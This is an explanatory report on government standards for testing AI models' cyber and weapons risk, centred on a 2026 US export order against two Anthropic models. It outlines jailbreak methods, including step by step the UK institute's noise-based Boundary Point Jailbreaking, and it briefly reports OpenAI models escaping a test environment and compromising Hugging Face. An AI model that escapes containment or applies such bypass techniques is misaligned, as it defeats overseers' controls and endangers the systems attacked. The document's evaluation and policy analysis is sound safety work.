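# Government-defined technical standards for measuring security risks in AI models

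## What a standard for measuring AI security risk contains

A government-defined standard for measuring AI security risk is a public or classified specification of what testers look for in an AI model, the conditions under which they test it, and how they score and report the results. Security risk here mainly means how much a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how weak the safeguards against that help are. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two models made by the American developer Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that one narrow way around a model's safeguards did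 not justify a recall. The episode raised the general question of how to measure whether a model is too dangerous to offer.

### Six parts and an invented test

Developers have mostly set their own tests and limits for security risk in company safety frameworks. A government standard that applies to all of them has to specify six things: the risk, the tasks used to test for it, how testers elicit the model's capabilities, the scoring rule, the threshold, and the consequence of crossing it. A hypothetical cyber test shows what each involves.

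If a standard defines the risk as a lone person with ordinary programming skills using a model to break into a mid-sized company's network, it leaves out experienced criminal gangs. Company thresholds often don't specify which kind of attacker they cover, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), so a developer may test with a novice in mind and underestimate what an expert could do with the same model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and their testing bodies, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to state what they have left out.

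The test uses forty simulated company networks. In each one, the model starts with control of an employee's laptop and has to reach a particular server and copy a marked file. The testers keep the networks secret because a model trained on the test material can score higher than it would on unseen material. Whether success in a simulation predicts success against a real company, which evaluators call external validity, depends on details such as whether the simulated company has anyone watching for intruders.

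Elicitation is how testers draw out a model's full ability, through tools, prompts, attempts, time and computing budget. In the invented test, they switch the safeguards off, supply standard hacking tools, allow ten attempts per network, and spend two weeks tuning the instructions on separate practice networks. The International Network counts tuning on the items used for the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. By that rule, the forty scored networks would require about 90 to 160 practice networks.

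Every standard must also balance making scores comparable with showing what each model can do. Giving every model identical prompts makes the scores easy to compare, but a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do for someone who tried harder. It makes sense for testers to try as hard as a real attacker would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades company frameworks, gave one company 50% on this point because its framework listed several techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities but never connected them to what attackers might do.

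The scoring rule alone can determine the result. Suppose a model has a 0.2 probability of solving any of the forty networks on each attempt, and all attempts are independent. If one success in ten attempts counts as solving a network, the chance of solving each is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, and the model should solve about 36 of the forty. If the score is the average over all attempts, the same model's expected score is 8 out of forty. If a network counts only when a majority of the ten attempts succeed, the chance per network falls below 1% and the most likely score is zero. The one-success rule suits an attacker who can fail nine times without anyone noticing, while the majority rule is better for judging whether a criminal could rely on the tool.

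If the threshold is twenty networks, the model is far above it under the first scoring rule and far below it under the other two. Sampling error also affects the result. A model that can solve half of all such networks would score between 14 and 26 on a given set of forty about 95% of the time, so a regulator needs a rule for results near the threshold.

Where a risk threshold should sit depends on what the model is compared with. Most company frameworks assess what a new model adds to the models already available. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that this can normalise intolerable risk step by step, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. The comparison is still appealing because withdrawing a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have protects nobody. Anthropic relied on this comparison in June, when it argued that other public models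 could find the same software flaws. A fixed baseline, such as what the same person could do without AI, avoids the drift but also flags models whose removal would change little.

The last part of a standard is the consequence of a score. A developer whose model scores twenty could have to give the government thirty days of access before release, limit access to vetted customers, or apply for a licence. The standard could also require only that the developer publish the score.

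The first four parts are measurement and the last two are policy. Testers can establish that a model solves 36 of 40 networks under stated conditions, but no experiment can determine whether 20 is too many or whether a thirty-day wait is the right response. Those answers depend on how much harm a society will accept and what it will give up to avoid it. The International Network keeps to measurement and leaves the interpretation of results out of its guide. The separation needs watching in practice, because an official who controls the number of attempts or the scoring rule can push a model over a threshold without changing the threshold itself.

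### Kinds of evaluation

The invented test is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do when its safeguards are off or do not interfere. Government testers also evaluate real models this way. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, reported that its AI testing centre had completed more than forty evaluations and that developers frequently gave it models whose safeguards they had reduced or removed.

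A safeguard evaluation leaves the protections on and measures how well they work. Testers look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past the protections, and record how much effort it took and how much harmful help the model then gave. The results can differ from those of a capability test, because a very capable model may be extremely hard to jailbreak and a weak one may comply with the first harmful request. In the American cases, the June order was based on a jailbreak, according to Anthropic, while Executive Order 14409 of the same month sorts models by their cyber capability. When a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) are public, it is safer to measure capability, since anyone can try to train the safeguards away.

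Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do, including what it does unasked. A model that can break into a company might never try, or it might try while doing some other job. The latter happened in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026) connects the incident with new calls for realistic testing. A high score on the forty networks would have shown at most that the models were capable of such an attack, without predicting that they would attempt one.

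None of these tests directly measures uplift, which is how much more a user can do with a model than with the tools already available. To measure it, testers need to compare groups of people. In the invented case, one group of programmers would use the model, and a comparable group would use only a search engine and ordinary hacking software. The result depends on how uplift is defined. The International Network compares the user with a status quo that may include internet search. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines uplift as help beyond what the person already knows, which would include help from a good library.

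DualChem, the benchmark FedScoop describes, also shows that one test can measure both capability and safeguards. Scale AI built it with NIST's testing centre from 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. On capability, models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. On safeguards, they answered most of the questions they had themselves flagged as possibly dangerous. Neither figure shows how far a novice would get in a laboratory with a model's help.

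### Guidance, consensus standards and technical regulations

A written test can have the legal standing of voluntary guidance, a consensus standard or a technical regulation. Voluntary guidance is advice that anyone may ignore. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. A consensus standard is adopted by a recognised standards body after companies, public authorities and other interested parties have worked through drafts and dealt with objections. It carries more authority than guidance, but compliance is still voluntary. Compliance with a technical regulation is compulsory, which is how the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade distinguishes a regulation from a standard.

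Advice on how to test also does not define a specific test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, which helps organisations build evaluations to fit their own aims. Two developers could both follow it and produce scores that are not comparable. NIST's newer evaluation programme, as PYMNTS reports, instead tests models on data that their developers have not seen. A threshold that applies to everyone needs something closer to the second approach.

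Guidance can become mandatory in several ways, the first of which is procurement. NIST says that sound evaluation should inform AI buyers' choices, and its testing centre has partnered with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, to work on evaluation methods, as Edwards reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). If that agency wrote the forty-network test into its purchasing terms, any developer that wanted federal customers would have to run it. Private buyers can also require the test by contract. If a bank did so, an AI supplier that skipped the test would be in breach.

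Legislators can also refer to a standard in a statute, or treat compliance with it as evidence that a company has met a legal duty. The European Union has partly done this with a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies may sign to show that they comply with its AI law. The International Network points out that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, so companies that sign it commit to meeting these research criteria.

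A voluntary review can also become hard to refuse without any new legal text. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary review of new models and stops short of formal licensing (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But a company that has watched the government cut off a competitor's product may not feel free to decline. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) describes the review as voluntary but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Conner (2026) goes further and describes it as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, while noting that the government has not published the framework. On this reading, the likely consequences of refusing matter more to a developer than whether the review is legally voluntary.

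### The bodies involved

NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and does not regulate. Its testing centre, formerly CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after a September executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). According to NIST, CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, chiefly of cyber, biological and chemical risks; it also represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, administers export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The National Security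 Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency within the Defense Department, leads the work on the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research organisation that tests advanced models, often before release, and publishes much of its method. It has no power to block a product. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, does technical work and also enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

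The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) develop consensus standards for AI through a joint committee, where national standards bodies draft the standards and vote on them. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and the European Commission can ask them for standards that support EU law.

### Export control

The US government shut off the two models in June using a body of law designed mostly for goods that cross borders. That law starts from the Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains. The list describes goods, software and technology and gives each entry a classification number. Many everyday commercial products are not listed and fall into a residual class, EAR99. An exporter who cannot tell where a product belongs can ask BIS, which under its regulations will determine whether an entry on the list describes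 the product.

The National Law Review describes a licence as BIS's official authorisation to export a restricted item. Whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Other departments also review licence applications, and their officials told the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

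BIS can also act outside the list by sending one company an is-informed letter to tell it that a named product now requires a licence. Nvidia, the chip maker, has received such letters about sales to China, according to the commentary on Mondaq.

Under the rule BIS sets out in *What is a deemed export?*, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A conversation or a shared file can be enough. The rule does not apply to releases to US citizens, permanent residents or certain protected persons, such as refugees. According to a summary on JD Supra, it covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. This distinction fits AI services poorly, because their customers ordinarily receive a model's answers and not its code or weights.

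A government can use these instruments in two ways. It can write a rule for a class of items, as China proposed to do in October 2026. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes a draft that would add forty items, many of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled technologies. It would prohibit 14 outright and require a licence for the other 26. The ministries gave the public a month to comment but required exporters to register immediately. A government can also issue an order against one item, as the United States did in June. An order is quick, and officials can fit it to a danger that nobody foresaw when drafting the list. But it binds only the company that receives it, and unless the government explains its reasons, competitors cannot tell whether to expect an order against their own models.

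A rule for a class of products takes longer than an order, and it will cover some harmless products and miss some dangerous ones. Unlike an order, it must also describe the class precisely enough for an exporter to work out in advance whether its product is covered. Purity may be enough to describe a metal. An AI model has to be described by a technical quantity, such as the computing power used to train it, or by a test result. A test result works only if the exporter and the government would get nearly the same score from the same model.

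## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

The US government published no test or score when it ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had been dealing with the company over an earlier Mythos model since April, when Anthropic gave that model to a small group of firms under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The firms were meant to use it to fix their own systems before attackers had anything similar. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the first group had 12 companies and that about 40 more American software companies joined later.

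### From release to restoration

On June 9, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable launch several times and that the government had not objected.

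Two days later Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

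Accounts of what happened on June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and that the government then acted reluctantly. A source at Anthropic instead said that the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes and was given no details of the threat. Anthropic said that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. The models were offline by about 10 p.m.

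News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the letter's main sentence. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

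The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic cut off all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address or an internet connection shows at most where a customer is, but whether the order covered someone depended on their nationality and immigration status. A Canadian in Boston on a student visa counted as a foreign person, while a Canadian with permanent residence there did not. Lutnick seems to have wanted the models offline. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called him that night after realising that the letter would have this effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

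Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but the talks soon stalled. The company presented changes to its safeguards. The NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, judged the changes inadequate, a US official told Axios, and Anthropic made further fixes.

On June 26, Lutnick eased the order for Mythos 5 only. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

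The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 returned to a smaller group of users, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

### The legal basis of the letter

The letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay that discusses the letter as Bloomberg published it on June 16. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), is an export regulation that lets BIS send an is-informed letter when it sees an unacceptable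 risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The order reached well beyond those countries, requiring a licence for a Danish hospital as well as a Chinese intelligence service. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country, on that basis.

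Four House members from both parties also questioned the use of the statute. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 sets out for identifying an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not formally approve is-informed letters. That describes how BIS handles such letters in general, but leaves open whether Commerce could skip the notice process in the statute it had cited.

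### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order is lawful under its own legal theory only if the model is a controlled item and exchanging text with it counts as exporting it.

Both points are doubtful. The export regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter named no such item. If the letter controlled the models themselves, Commerce was treating an AI model as controlled technology for the first time. It had previously dealt only with weights and source code.

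The larger dispute is over the exchange of text. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote access to software as not being an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. The cloud industry has relied on these opinions ever since. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to a technology does not release it, because the user does not learn how the technology works. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill would make little sense if BIS already had that authority.

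The Harvard Law Review essay anticipates that Commerce will reply with an argument about distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. If those answers let a rival rebuild much of the original model's ability, then access to the model does give part of it away. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a skilled engineer can, with enough work, turn it back into source code.

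Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested instead that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a regulated item. Release would not be in doubt, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the two models and did not mention particular outputs.

The existing rules support the objectors' case on ordinary customers. The order had a stronger legal basis for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since access to weights probably counts as a release. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

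Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Anthropic's Fable 5. It sued the US government on June 23 in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to vacate the order, which it said was doing existential harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main basis for American sanctions. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which the sanctions law protects.

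Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from its own law firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore did not rule on whether using a hosted model is an export, and Commerce could rely on the same theory again.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic wrote on June 30 that Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic had sounded milder in its June 12 statement, where it described a few minor, already known vulnerabilities and said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it. Amazon said it does not share details of its discussions with governments.

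Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and GPT-5.4.

But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and its post does not include the prompts, number of attempts or success rates. Those details could change the conclusion, because a weak model may confirm a flaw when pointed to the right lines of code but fail to find it in a whole program. Anthropic did not explain which task it had tested.

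Most outside security experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response went far beyond what was in it. She thought the researchers had asked the questions that defenders ask every day. She had received the report from Anthropic and did not rerun the tests.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order that Facebook's former security chief, Alex Stamos, organised, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the signatories, who included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, argued that other leading models had the same issue. Their judgement is good evidence that the behaviour Amazon reported is a normal part of defensive work, but weaker evidence about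 what Fable 5 would have done for a determined attacker who used the same opening to ask for more.

### The government's concern about diversion

The administration published no statement of its reasons, so its case has to be pieced together from officials' remarks and press reports. The strongest version rests on the danger of the model underneath the safeguards. An administration official told Axios that no other model passed the bar that Mythos had set, and Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was one of these models with protections added, and Amazon's researchers got past those protections within days of the launch. The modest results of the first known bypass would then matter little, because nobody could tell what a foreign intelligence service might extract with a month of work.

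Officials also doubted Anthropic's control over who was using Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, partly relaying reports in the Washington Post, write that the company proposed giving access to 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China; the company named in some news accounts denied any such link. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed source as saying officials suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos.

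A licence requirement suits this second worry because it lets the government decide who receives the item. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not address it. But the government could have asked Anthropic to cut off specific partners instead. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when officials asked. Doubts about the Mythos partners also do not explain why the public had to lose Fable 5. Both worries seem to have mattered, since Mythos 5 came back first, for users whom Commerce had approved, and Fable 5 came back after Anthropic had changed its safeguards.

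It is unclear whether the government tested Fable 5 before it acted. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He added that CAISI, not BIS, does such assessments. The US official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests once it became clear the issue needed attention. Neither gave a date, method or result. Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence.

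### The terms on which the order ended

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors exchanges with the model and blocks those that look harmful. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. (CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%.)

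The percentage applies only to that one technique and does not measure resistance to jailbreaks in general. Even for that technique, an attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's monitoring may catch a persistent user. The company also says that what gets through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

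CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers agreed both were extraordinarily strong, but the company's summary of this government evaluation includes no results. The US official's account, in which CAISI and the NSA rejected the first fixes, sounds less favourable. Both accounts could be true if the testers thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this particular gap closed.

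The classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which mostly affects the defenders who had protested against the order. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's safeguards to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic considered the Amazon bypass to be among these probably harmless requests.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

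- It will give designated agencies early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help the evaluators.
- When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also share its threat reports before publication and take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Executive Order 14409 set up.
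- It will form teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this work was already under way. Anthropic did not describe the commitments as conditions of the withdrawal, but Lutnick mentioned in his June 26 letter a promise to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Separately, the company began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

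### No published measure, threshold, deadline or appeal

The administration official who spoke to Axios in June said that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the government. Developers could not apply this threshold because the government had not published a way to measure Mythos level. The four House members asked which criteria and evidence Commerce had used, whether it had evaluated all models against the same standard, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. They also asked what would lead the department to rescind the order and who would decide. In August, the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) still described serious concerns about process and transparency.

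Anthropic said it had 90 minutes to act. The government set no deadline for its own decision. The June 12 letter included instructions for applying for a licence but no factual findings that the company could dispute, and officials announced no procedure for appealing the order. According to Defense One (2026), the security leaders had asked in their open letter for transparent enforcement with time to fix problems, and for democratic rule-making with input from industry and academia. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

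Other developers also had reason to adjust to the order. On June 26, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it did so at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary path in the executive order. According to Mayer Brown, BIS could use the same powers more openly. Once it identifies the technical parameters that concern it, it could publish them as a temporary entry on the Commerce Control List, where every developer could read them.

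## A proposed severity scale for jailbreaks

When Anthropic and the US government argued in June over how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was, they had no agreed scale for rating it. In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

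### The case against requiring no jailbreaks

Probably every current model would fail a simpler standard that required safeguards nobody can get past. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how quickly the balance between attack and defence has shifted. In January 2026, testers spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on an Anthropic defence without finding a universal jailbreak (one technique that works on many different harmful requests). If those attempts were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, we could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 1 in 66,000. But attackers don't choose their attempts at random, and they invent new methods.

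The UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreaking method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking in February. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and distorts the text with random noise until some of them get through. The attacker uses the share that gets through as a score to tell whether a change to the attack has helped. The attacker then removes the noise bit by bit while keeping the score high, until the prompts read normally and still work. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

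There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that any model could pass. On June 9, NIST (2026) announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, summarises Vassilev's result as showing that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

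The newsletter's explanation for this, that finite rules cannot cover the infinite ways of phrasing a request, is incomplete, because a single rule such as "Refuse every prompt that contains the word 'exploit'" covers infinitely many prompts. A system that refused everything would have no jailbreaks, so the result can hold only for systems that must answer some requests. The hard part is separating harmful requests from harmless ones without a mistake.

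As summarised, the result means that every fixed set of safeguards has some prompt that gets past it. It does not estimate how long an attacker would need to find that prompt, or how dangerous the answer would be. Adding a safeguard after each discovery produces another finite set with its own gaps, which is why NIST presents the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating. A regulator therefore cannot sensibly demand a certificate that a model is impossible to jailbreak, but it can demand that serious jailbreaks be rare and hard to find.

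A zero-jailbreak rule would also push developers to block more legitimate work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the argument that removing the ability behind the Fable 5 prompts would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

Fable 5's safeguards show why the kind of failure matters. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories and sets its classifiers to block everything in the two most dangerous: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a network to test its defences. As a safety margin, the classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems. They are meant to allow benign uses, such as debugging. Under a pass-fail rule, a prompt that gets the model to scan a public website counts as the same failure as one that gets it to write ransomware. Anthropic classed every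 jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as the minor kind, like the website scan.

### How the scale works

Graders score a jailbreak on four axes. Two describe what it gives an attacker, and two describe how soon it could become a real-world problem.

| Axis | What graders assess | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful use takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
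| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

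The scale covers hacking expertise under capability gain and prompting expertise under ease of weaponization. A technique that takes a specialist days of prompting but produces an attack that professional hackers could not have built would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If the model produces fifty supposed flaws and only an expert can tell which three are real, the gain is lower because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

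The graders add the four scores, and the sum determines the initial level. There is one exception: if capability gain is zero, they stop, and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Without this rule, a useless technique could collect points for being famous and easy to use. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports examples from both ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4. It rates help with an SQL injection taken from common tutorials as CJS-0. (SQL injection is an old attack that slips database commands into a website's input fields.)

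Graders may raise the initial level but not lower it. Anthropic allows increases because the formula may underestimate the risk. A narrow, unreliable jailbreak might still reveal a critical, previously unknown flaw in very widely used software. A jailbreak might also have no quick fix, or become more dangerous when combined with another. The ban on reductions prevents a developer that grades its own model from calculating a high score and then finding reasons to lower it.

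The scale would probably have supported Anthropic in the case that prompted it. If the company's comparison with weaker models was sound, the capability gain was zero, and the finding over which the government restricted two models would have been graded informational. The grade could have been higher if the comparison was unfair, so it depends on the same disputed test as the original argument.

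### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software that records what a program does. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021, when an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable. Attackers could use it to steal data or install ransomware, among other things. Apache, which maintains Log4j, released a patch in December.

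In Anthropic's example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell. If this happens in December 2021, and no other tool or model can find the flaw, the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. If it happens today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even though the model has done the same thing.

CJS-0 means only that the jailbroken model would add nothing to what attackers already have. The flaw itself can still do harm. In February 2024, more than two years after the patch for Log4Shell, attackers were still almost certain to exploit it. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*, part of an online guide to ranking software flaws, gives it a score that month of about 0.976 on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

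A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it causes problems in a law. Suppose a statute required a developer to suspend any model with a known jailbreak at CJS-3 or above. A model could be over the limit in March and under it in June because a competitor had released something just as capable. The developer could not tell from tests of its own model whether it had to suspend it. The developer would also benefit whenever dangerous capabilities became common, the same drift that affects company thresholds. The ban on lowering a score would not prevent this, because it applies only within one assessment, and a new assessment starts from the tools available at the time.

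Legislators could fix the baseline by listing the tools and models that count as of a given date. Developers would then know what the baseline was, but the law would eventually cover models that add nothing new. A list that an agency updates every few months seems more workable, if the agency publishes it. A changing baseline would also give a suspended developer a stated ground for getting the order lifted, which Anthropic lacked in June.

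Anthropic loosened its own limits within weeks. In early July, it still aimed to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, says that the model lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searching for them in compiled programs, a technique attackers use more often. Fable 5.1 adopted the same policy for source code in September, less than three months after Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround in June to get Fable 5 to identify flaws in code.

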